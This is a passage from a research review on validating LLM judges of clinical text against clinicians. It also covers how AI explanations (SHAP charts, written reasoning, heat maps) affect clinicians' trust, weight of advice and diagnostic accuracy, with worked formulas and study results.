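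The overlap labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 Mini assigned them using a few examples that two of the researchers had annotated, and the paper doesn't report how often a person would have chosen the same label. The instructions also influenced some results. The researchers told GPT-5 Mini to use the category for minor or out-of-scope omissions sparingly, yet they take its low share, fewer than 0.1% of missed omissions, as a sign of sound clinical judgment.

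The study's largest gap is that it never compares two clinicians' reasons with each other. An overlap of 24.6% would be close to the human level if two clinicians named the same omissions only 30% of the time, but poor if they did so 80% of the time.

The judges were not the strongest available in late 2026, either. GPT-5 Mini dates from August 2025 and the other two models are older, so newer judges may find more of the omissions that clinicians care about. Completeness also seems unusually hard to judge. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an LLM judge graded answers to patients' questions about eye problems. Cohen's kappa between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for accuracy but 0.44 for completeness, and kappa between the ophthalmologist and a resident was only 0.57 for completeness.

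### What a match with radiologists' error counts can show

Developers of radiology software usually validate a score by correlating it with the error counts in ReXVal, which come from six radiologists. Li and colleagues, in *ReEvalMed*, object that these counts are an unreliable standard. For each error category, they calculated the correlation between every pair of radiologists' counts. The average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from -0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. The radiologists agree much better on the total number of errors, so ReXVal is a reasonable test of a total but a poor test of whether software found the right kinds of error, which is what an explanation lists.

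Li's team had a language model make one change at a time to real reports, and clinicians checked the results. In half of the 400 pairs of original and changed reports, the change is a clinically significant error, such as moving rib fractures from the left side to the right. In the other half, the change is harmless, such as replacing "mass" with "lesion". On a scale of 0 to 100, GREEN averaged 74.3 on the significant errors and 74.8 on the harmless changes.

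The near-tie is less damaging to GREEN than it looks, because the 74.3 for significant errors is about what its formula should return for one error in a report of ordinary length. The researchers left plenty of surrounding text in those pairs, and GREEN gives 75 to a report with three matches and one significant error. The 74.8 for harmless changes is too low, because a harmless change adds no significant error and these pairs should score 100. The researchers often cut them down to the altered phrase, and GREEN must often have treated the change as an error or failed to match the two phrases. For changes in severity, harmless changes even averaged lower than significant ones, at about 62 against 77.

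Li and colleagues also arranged edited versions of four reports in order of severity, from changes in style to outright contradictions. Every metric they tested gave higher scores to the reports with one significant error than to those with minor factual slips. The slips had changed more of the wording, which probably explains the difference. The scores were also higher for reports that contradicted themselves than for reports with several significant errors. This second result is weaker evidence against the metrics, because radiologists could reasonably disagree about which of those is worse, and four reports are very few.

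A metric can also match the error counts for reasons unrelated to errors. Schwartz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.546 between report length and pooled error counts, so any score that falls with length will seem to detect errors. They demonstrated the effect with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. When they compared only candidates for the same radiograph, BLEU-4 gave the better score to the report with fewer errors 45.1% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When they pooled all the radiographs, this rose to 70.7%. Every metric that uses a reference report gained between 7.1 and 25.6 percentage points from pooling. Their own metric lost 9.3 points, which gave them an interest in recommending comparisons within one radiograph, but their argument for such comparisons is sound.

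The radiologists still disagreed when the reports being compared were on the same radiograph. Schwartz's team had two radiologists record errors in 200 reports, half of them written by AI models. When the two ranked the AI-written and radiologist-written reports on each radiograph by number of omissions, the tau-b between their rankings was only 0.39. The choice of radiologist could also decide whether a metric appeared to work. Among the AI-written reports, CRIMSON's ranking agreed with one radiologist's omission counts in 63% of pairs and with the other's in 49%.

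None of these tests examined the software's explanations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not. But their dataset, unlike ReXVal, includes an explanation of why each change is or isn't significant, so researchers could use it to check whether GREEN or an LLM judge gives the same reason.

### Comparing judges with physicians criterion by criterion

Several studies from 2026 split the overall grade into criteria such as accuracy and safety and compare the software's scores with physicians' scores on each. This is closer to comparing reasons because it shows which aspects of quality they score differently.

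Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, had GPT-5.2 and clinicians rate two tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared a judge with six physicians who had rated AI-written second opinions on difficult cases. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used the majority vote of three judges to grade replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement depended heavily on the criterion:

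| Texts graded | Measure | Closest agreement | Weakest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on urgency, one of the two tools | Spearman correlation, where 1 is best | accuracy of the diagnosis, 0.48 | fluency, 0.01 |
| Second opinions | average error on a scale of 0 to 3, where 0 is best | choice of specialists, 0.33 | final conclusion, 1.67 |
| Replies to users with psychosis | Cohen's kappa | "No Referral", 0.97 | "Embellishes", 0.34 |

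An overall figure would not show these gaps. The three judges in the psychosis study had a respectable kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus across all criteria, but a judge with an average error of 1.67 on a four-level scale for one criterion is nearly useless for that criterion.

Giving the judge more information improved its agreement with clinicians on some criteria. When GPT-5.2 also received example outputs from clinicians, its correlation with clinicians on whether the advice was appropriate rose from 0.31 to 0.73, but its correlation on fluency stayed near zero.

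*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight model judges with experts on German hospital texts. On summaries of nursing records, all the judges agreed closely with the experts about whether the text was comprehensible and well organized, but much less about whether it was accurate. A judge that replaced the experts would therefore be most reliable on the criteria that matter least to patients. Replacing the experts' scores with the judges' changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners in comparisons of two texts, and missed 10.2% of the clinical errors.

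Pakull and colleagues also report that judges differ most from experts on the texts where the experts agree, which would be worrying because those should be the clear cases. However, this finding depends on comparing the judge's ratings with the whole spread of expert ratings, a measure that penalizes any deviation more heavily when the experts are unanimous. The judges' average distance from the median expert rating was slightly smaller on those texts than on the others.

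Other studies found that LLM judges do about as well as physicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether short exam answers were correct. The best model had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for a physician. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted answers about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a group of LLM judges came closer to the original expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases. These results are convincing for these tasks. The first two studies used clear categories, and Philipp's team also supplied the correct answer,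 which left the judges less room to apply their own standards.

All of these studies compare scores or categories, but none compares the reasons behind them. Bokov's judge had to write its reasons along with each score, but the researchers evaluated only the scores. They also used an automated search to find instructions that brought the judge's scores closer to the physicians'. This reduced the average error in its factual accuracy scores on new cases from 1.22 to 0.63, but the team admits that several of the resulting instructions had drifted from the meaning of their criteria. A judge tuned this way may match physicians' scores more often while applying a standard they would not recognize as their own.

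### Whether clinicians share a standard

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) is unusual in having clinicians and an LLM judge assess explanations directly. The explanations were for the output of models that analyze patient measurements over time. For each of 50 episodes, four specialists and the judge compared two explanations made by different methods and chose the better one for clinical reasoning, for usefulness for action and for faithfulness. Overall, the clinicians' majority votes favored the same method as the judge on all three criteria.

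On individual episodes, the judge and the clinicians hardly agreed. The average kappa between the judge and a clinician was -0.03 for reasoning, -0.01 for usefulness and 0.08 for faithfulness, where 0 means chance agreement. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another either, with kappas of 0.04, 0.18 and -0.06. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging free text on several loosely defined qualities at once. Choosing between two fluent explanations is also harder than listing the errors in a report, so clinicians may agree more about the errors. But since the four experienced specialists didn't agree on which explanation was better, a judge that matches one of them may not match another.

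## Whether explanations make clinicians trust and accept a score

Clinicians may trust software more when it explains its output, even if they disagree about which explanation is better. Researchers have tested this for diagnoses, risk estimates and treatment advice, but not for report scores.

### Asking clinicians whether they trust the software

In a trust questionnaire, clinicians mark how far they agree with statements such as "the software is reliable", often from 1 to 5, and researchers add up or average the marks. The System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on how easy software is to use, has five favorable and five unfavorable statements. Researchers subtract 1 from each favorable statement's mark, subtract each unfavorable statement's mark from 5, add the results, and multiply by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. A clinician who marks every favorable statement 4 and every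 unfavorable one 2 gives the software 30 × 2.5 = 75.

Clinicians clearly want explanations, but that doesn't mean explanations change what they do. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac*, 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model explained why software had classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Eleven agreed that such a report "increases trust" in the prediction. No group rated the predictions without the reports, so the survey recorded the cardiologists' opinion and didn't measure the reports' effect on trust. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before they had seen any, and their ratings hardly changed after they saw some.

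### How far advice moves a clinician

Researchers can also watch what clinicians do with advice. The clinician gives a first estimate, sees the software's and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the size of the clinician's change as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. Suppose a radiologist first scores a draft report 0.80, the software scores it 0.60 and the radiologist settles on 0.65. The weight of advice is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. It would be 0 if the radiologist ignored the software and 1 if the radiologist adopted its score.

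*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats this movement as a behavioral measure of trust that is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. However, the formula gives no value when the first estimate already equals the advice. It also ignores direction, so a radiologist who moved from 0.80 to 0.85, away from the software's 0.60, would get 0.25. People can also move for reasons other than trust. For example, a radiologist who reads that the draft omits a pneumothorax may look at the image again and see it. Most importantly, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct. In the first example, it is 0.75 whether the draft deserved 0.60 or 0.80.

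People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an adviser's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward advisers who seemed poor, 48% toward those who seemed good, and 37% toward those whose description suggested neither. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two likely causes. People stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If the missing reasons are part of the problem, an explanation should move people closer to the adviser's estimate.

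Explanations led participants to rely more on a prediction in a small experiment reported in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022). The 28 participants, including 20 nurses and five doctors, estimated two patients' chances of a heart attack from their medical histories. They saw only the software's prediction for one patient, and for the other they also saw which earlier conditions had influenced it, with a short written summary. The median weight of advice, which measures how far participants moved their estimates toward the prediction, was 0.31 with the explanation and lower without it.

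The prediction was always 100% and always right, because the researchers had selected only patients whose heart attacks the software had predicted correctly. Someone who raised their estimate from 60% to 72% would have a weight of 12/40 = 0.30 and a more accurate estimate. Every move toward the advice was an improvement, so the experiment can't show what the same explanations would do when the prediction is wrong.

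### A chart, a written interpretation or neither

A larger experiment separated the effect of a chart from that of added text. The chart used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. In an invented example, a model predicts a 20% risk of needing a transfusion for the average patient, 50% if the patient is anemic, 30% if the operation is long and 70% if both are true. Anemia adds 30 points when it is added first and 40 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. The length of the operation adds 10 or 20 points, for an average of 15. The chart would show these values as bars, which add to the starting 20% to give the prediction: 20 + 35 + 15 = 70. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added.

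In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), the participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing the software's advice. Each clinician used three versions of the software, with six cases per version. One version showed the result alone, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added the chart and a written clinical interpretation. The order of the versions varied between clinicians, so practice would not favor one of them. These are the averages:

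| Measure | Result alone | With SHAP chart | With chart and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The trust and satisfaction figures are sums of questionnaire marks, and higher is better on every row.

The written interpretation raised the weight of advice about as much as the chart had. The average rating for "unnecessarily complex" stayed just below 2 out of 5 in all three versions of the software, while the rating for wanting to use it frequently rose from 3.0 to 3.6 to 4.1.

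Senior doctors changed most. Faculty members gave the bare result a weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.51 among residents, but both groups reached 0.73 with the interpretation. Among clinicians in surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 29.0 to 30.9, much as it did elsewhere, but weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, which could be chance. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the explanations would have seemed to work equally well on them.

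The satisfaction row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire had clinicians rate whether the explanation was clear, complete and detailed enough, and they could hardly give high marks to a version without one. The rise from 27.0 to 31.9 is more informative because both of those versions had an explanation. The clinicians also used all three versions and could probably guess which one the researchers expected to do best, which may have affected their answers. No version had the interpretation without the chart, so the text alone might have done as well as the two together.

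The published abstract does not state who wrote the interpretations and does not mention any deliberately wrong advice. If physicians wrote the interpretations, the experiment shows what good medical writing can add, and text from a language model might have a different effect. None of the four measures shows whether the final decisions were right, and greater acceptance is a benefit only if the advice is sound.

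The interpretation may also be less faithful than the chart. SHAP values come from the model's own output, so the chart is at least evidence of what determined the prediction. In the invented example, an interpretation might say that anemic patients tolerate blood loss poorly. This is true and would convince a surgeon, but the calculation contains only the 35 points. Medical knowledge that the software did not use may therefore help persuade the clinician.

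Explanations don't always raise trust. When Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) gave sonographers predictions with and without explanations, the explanations made them more confident but had no significant effect on their trust or on how much they relied on the software. The effects varied among the sonographers.

### What two reviews counted

The largest collection of results comes from Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, who found 51 studies in which health professionals had evaluated explanations of software that reads medical images. They counted how many studies found that explanations improved each outcome:

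| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ud Din and colleagues found that trust improved in 73% of the studies that measured it. This count gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as one of 97, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. In the largest study, the 118 participants trusted one kind of explanation more than two others. The reviewers count these participants among their 861 clinicians but also describe them as non-experts.

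The figure for better decisions, 23 of 34, probably overstates the benefit of explanations, because some studies compared software that gave explanations with no software. In one of the review's examples of a positive effect, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons was 82.5% without the software, 87.7% with its diagnosis alone, and 88.5% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

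Clinicians' self-assessments can also be misleading. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that the review describes, participants often overestimated how well they had understood an explanation. Some clinicians who rate an explanation as clear may therefore have misunderstood it.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns written text. The review lists 101 uses of explanation methods, of which 45 belong to a family that mostly produces heat maps, colored overlays marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It has no category for explanations written in sentences. The closest methods, which produce if-then rules or decision trees, account for four of the uses. An average over heat maps is a poor guide to how clinicians will respond to written explanations, because a sentence about an omitted pneumothorax makes a claim they can check, while a heat map on a chest X-ray shows them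 where to look.

An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), covered ten studies published by March 2023 and found a less favorable pattern. Explanations raised trust in five studies and could either raise or lower it in two. The other three found no effect according to the abstract, but one of them was inconclusive according to the discussion.

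Even the five favorable studies tested different things. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered the results easier to explain were also more inclined to trust the software. Both measures were opinions, so physicians who already liked the software may have given high marks on both. By contrast, a study that showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations found that the annotations had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their diagnoses.

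Rosenbacke and colleagues describe only one of the ten studies as using explanations in natural language. That study concerned intensive care patients who might carry drug-resistant bacteria, and the clinicians reported that charts and text together increased their trust. The number of clinicians and the way trust was measured were not clearly reported. The two reviews therefore give good reason to expect explanations often raise trust, but very little evidence about explanations like those attached to scores of medical reports.

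### Trust and shared reasons in melanoma diagnosis

Clinicians might trust an explanation because it gives the reasons they would have given. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with software that examines magnified photographs of skin. The software looks for features from a list that dermatologists use, such as gray patterns or black dots at the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features of melanoma. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image. As with GREEN, the explanation is faithful to the last step, in which the software goes from the features it found to a diagnosis.

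The 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, saw the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart:

1. They diagnosed each image unaided, chose their reasons from the list of features and marked them on the image.
2. They diagnosed the images again with the software's diagnosis in view.
3. They diagnosed them a third time with the diagnosis and its explanation.

In the second and third rounds, the clinicians also rated their trust in the software's diagnosis from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations increased trust by 17.5%. Their published averages suggest a much smaller rise, from about 6.7 to 7.0, or 3% to 4%. The 17.5% is probably an average of the percentage changes for single images, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and -50% average +25%, although the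 mean rating is still 3.

Some of the rise may not come from the explanations, because everyone saw them in the last round, after viewing the same images twice and practicing with the software for one round. Diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly between the second and third rounds.

The researchers compared reasons using the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the number the clinician named and the number the software named. If a clinician names two features and the software names three, with one in common, the overlap is 2 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.40. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the software and 0.28 between two clinicians, so the software's reasons matched a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did. DeLucia's study of medical answers lacked this comparison.

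Trust rose only slightly with this overlap. When the clinician and the software made the same diagnosis, the correlation was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how the trust marks ranked. The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma and -0.10 when both diagnosed a harmless mole. For moles, the software's most common reason was "melanoma simulator", a mole that looks like a melanoma. Many of the clinicians disagreed with that label, which may explain the negative correlation.

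Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. Clinicians gave an average trust mark of 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the software's and 4.80 when it didn't. Each explanation stated whether the evidence for a feature was strong or weak, but this made no difference to trust. The average mark was 6.95 for diagnoses with strong evidence and 6.96 for those without it. These clinicians seem to have trusted the software mainly when it confirmed their own view.

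If radiologists behave the same way, they will trust a score that matches their impression of a draft report, regardless of which errors the explanation lists. A developer who sees trust rise after adding explanations could easily conclude that radiologists find the explanations sound, when many radiologists may have paid more attention to the score.

### When clinicians want an explanation

Interviews suggest why the reasons may get so little attention. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff members at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a mock-up of software that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. It explained the estimate by listing the information that influenced it most.

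One participant would open the explanation only if the software's estimate differed from their own impression of the patient. Wu and colleagues found this pattern across the interviews, and it fits the melanoma results, in which trust depended mostly on agreement.

Participants also wanted explanations that would help them act. A risk estimate of 67% is of limited use to a clinician who can already see from blood tests that treatment is failing. But if the explanation attributes a large part of that risk to homelessness, the clinician can ask a social worker to look for housing. Similarly, a useful explanation of a report score would identify the doubtful sentence and the part of the image to check.

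Clinicians disagreed about how much detail an explanation should give. Some wanted to see how much each factor contributed, while one had little interest in which factors carried more weight. Several cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* favored a quick SHAP chart by default, with a more detailed explanation available when the prediction seemed uncertain. Five of them also said that trust builds slowly and depends on continued use, so a single session may be a poor guide to how clinicians will treat the software after a year.

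In the HIV interviews, participants said what they expected to do, and the mock-up gave them little chance to do it. It showed three patients with example risk levels that the researchers had made up. The explanations came from a real model but did not explain those risk levels. Wu's team told participants that the levels were not real predictions. Participants still rated their trust at 3.96 out of 5 on average, which shows that people can give favorable answers about an explanation that has no connection to the risk level beside it.

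Reading explanations only after disagreeing with a score saves time, but errors can go unnoticed when the clinician and the score agree. Suppose a radiologist overlooks the small pneumothorax in the example pair and considers the draft acceptable. A low score would lead the radiologist to open the explanation, which names the omission. If the software also underrated the error and gave a high score, the radiologist would have no reason to open the explanation, even if it listed the pneumothorax. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a related problem in a study of cancer prescribing, in which some clinicians skipped the explanations and others searched them for support for decisions they had already made.

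## Whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong

Accepting more advice improves clinicians' decisions only if enough of the extra advice is right. The review by Ud Din and colleagues found that few studies test whether the extra advice is right. The studies that do test this look at diagnoses, usually from X-rays or scans, rather than scores of reports.

### Weighing right advice against wrong

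A clinician with software can reach the right answer by following right advice or by correcting wrong advice. Accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times F + (1 - p) \times C$$

where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *F* the share of right advice that clinicians follow and *C* the share of wrong advice that they correct.

Suppose, as an invented case, that explanations make clinicians more willing to go along with the software in general. They follow 92% of right advice instead of 85%, and they correct 30% of wrong advice instead of 40%. Whether this helps depends on how good the software is:

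| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 61.0% | -1.5 |
| 80% | 76.0% | 79.6% | +3.6 |
| 90% | 80.5% | 85.8% | +5.3 |

The change is 7*p* − 10(1 − *p*) points, which is zero when *p* is 10/17, or about 0.59. In general, the break-even point is the loss in correction divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in following. In the earlier example of 100 drafts, the clinician followed right advice 5 points more often but overrode wrong advice 40 points less often, so the software would have had to be right more than 40/45 of the time, or 89%, for the explanations to help.

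A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations will help with a weaker program because they helped with a stronger one. Better software also makes the average look better, even if the explanations make clinicians worse at catching its mistakes. In 1,000 cases with *p* at 0.8, the explanations in the table lead clinicians to follow right advice 56 more times and to leave 20 more errors uncorrected. The formula gives a net gain of 36, but a hospital might not accept the trade if the 20 errors were missed pneumothoraces.

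Published rates of "following" and "overriding" don't always correspond to *F* and *C*. A clinician who would have made the right diagnosis alone still counts as following right advice, so *F* may be high even if the software helped little. Some researchers therefore record the clinician's unaided answer first and look only at cases where it differs from the advice. Overriding wrong advice also doesn't always produce the right answer. It does when the only choice is to accept a draft or send it back, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may write down another wrong one.

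### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

The strongest evidence for written explanations comes from an experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words, and only fully correct answers counted.

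The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and left GPT-4's mistakes in. The last column gives each group's accuracy compared with the group that had no AI, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Radiologists | What GPT-4 provided | Average length | GPT-4 right | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | nothing | | | |
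| Diagnosis | 24 | one diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 (-1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential list | 30 | five possible diagnoses, likeliest first, with short reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (-4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | one diagnosis with the reasoning behind it | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI. It also outperformed the group that saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the differential group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

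Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures on following advice give less support to that than to a simpler account. These are the shares of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first one on its list:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Diagnosis | Differential list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
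| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning overrode 69.6% of the wrong diagnoses, about as many as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (69% to 75%). The reasoning made them somewhat more likely to follow right advice than radiologists who saw little or no explanation. The researchers emphasize a different comparison, with the differential group, which overrode only 20% to 37% of the wrong diagnoses.

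The differential lists did badly even though their five entries included the right diagnosis as often as the step-by-step advice was right. Spitzer's team suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists choose from it instead of considering other diagnoses. That may be true, but it doesn't fully explain why radiologists so often accepted a wrong first entry when a better one might be further down the list.

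### How much of the gain came from the explanations

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis with little explanation. The groups therefore received advice of different quality as well as different explanations.

The published rates and group sizes imply that radiologists followed about 88.9% of right diagnoses in the diagnosis group and 92.4% in the step-by-step group. The term *p* × *F* is then 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 points in the diagnosis group and 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 in the step-by-step group. The difference of 7.2 points is as large as the whole gain. If both groups had followed right advice 88.9% of the time, the better advice alone would have raised the term to 0.80 × 88.9 = 71.1. So up to roughly 4.4 of the 7.2 points may come from GPT-4 being right about one more case.

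The other term, right answers despite wrong advice, must have been about the same in both groups. The step-by-step group saw four wrong diagnoses instead of five, so it may have corrected a slightly larger share, but four cases are too few to tell. It can't have corrected many, because Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, which puts the step-by-step group below 80%. Cases with right advice contributed 73.9 points, so corrections contributed fewer than 6.1 of a possible 20. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses but found the right one less than a third of the time.

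The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the quality of the advice in two ways. In one analysis, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. In the other, they kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the differential list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI, and the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. Accuracy that high suggests GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how explanations affect clinicians when the advice is wrong.

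The effect also shrank when the team adjusted for how long the radiologists spent, how much they wrote and how long GPT-4's output was. The lead of step-by-step explanations over no AI fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points, and their lead over a diagnosis alone fell from 7.2 to 2.5. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems, because extra length and reading time are part of a step-by-step explanation, and adjusting for them may remove some of its real effect. Everyone in a group also read the same 20 outputs, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of the text's length from that of its format.

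Adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the lead over no AI was 15.1 points. The paper reports an adjusted lead of 7.0 points over a diagnosis alone, with an interval that includes zero (-0.9 to 14.9). It reports the same 7.0 points and interval for a comparison with the control group, so one of the two results is probably a mistake.

A hospital that switched GPT-4 from short answers to step-by-step ones would get both the better diagnoses and the reasoning, so the 12.2 points are a fair estimate of their combined effect in this experiment. To measure the effect of the reasoning alone, researchers would have to show two groups identical diagnoses and give only one group the explanation.

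### Text, heat maps or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran an experiment much closer to that design and found that written explanations misled clinicians. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the software suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

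Every participant read 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers presented these as four different AI systems, but the same image model made all the suggestions. They chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. To correct a wrong suggestion, a participant only had to reject it.

The explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. The model first selected a finding and then generated a sentence to go with it. Three radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, separately from whether the suggestion was right.

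Averaged over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants who read only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only a heat map. Because 30% of suggestions were wrong, a loss of 7.3 points on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points. A gain of about 3.1 points on the other 70% would offset this, so an explanation can increase overreliance without changing average accuracy.

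Text explanations made participants more likely to accept suggestions in general. Participants accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone and an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when a right suggestion had a poor explanation, where accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with a heat map. It hurt most when a wrong suggestion had a relatively correct explanation, where participants with text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the software than those without any explanation.

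An explanation can be correct while the suggestion is wrong, because a true observation may fit more than one disease. In the example pair, "there is a patchy opacity in the right lower lung" is true of the X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung. If the software wrongly suggests pneumonia, a doctor who checks the sentence will find the opacity and may think it confirms the diagnosis.

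Participants did best with text and a heat map together, as long as right suggestions had the better explanations and wrong suggestions had the worse ones. Accuracy in those cases was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and either 4.3 or 6.3 points higher than with no explanation (the paper gives both figures). The benefit of the combination was still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but some of the experiment's other effects were not.

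Developers who followed the participants' opinions would have chosen the wrong design. Participants rated text as the most useful kind of explanation and thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both were right equally often. They also took longer with text, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 for the suggestion alone.

### Boxes and example images

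Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. These were the rates of correct diagnoses:

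| Advice | Box on the image | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

If 75% of the advice is right, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with example images. Compared with example images, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so overall accuracy would be higher with boxes for any software that is right more than a quarter of the time.

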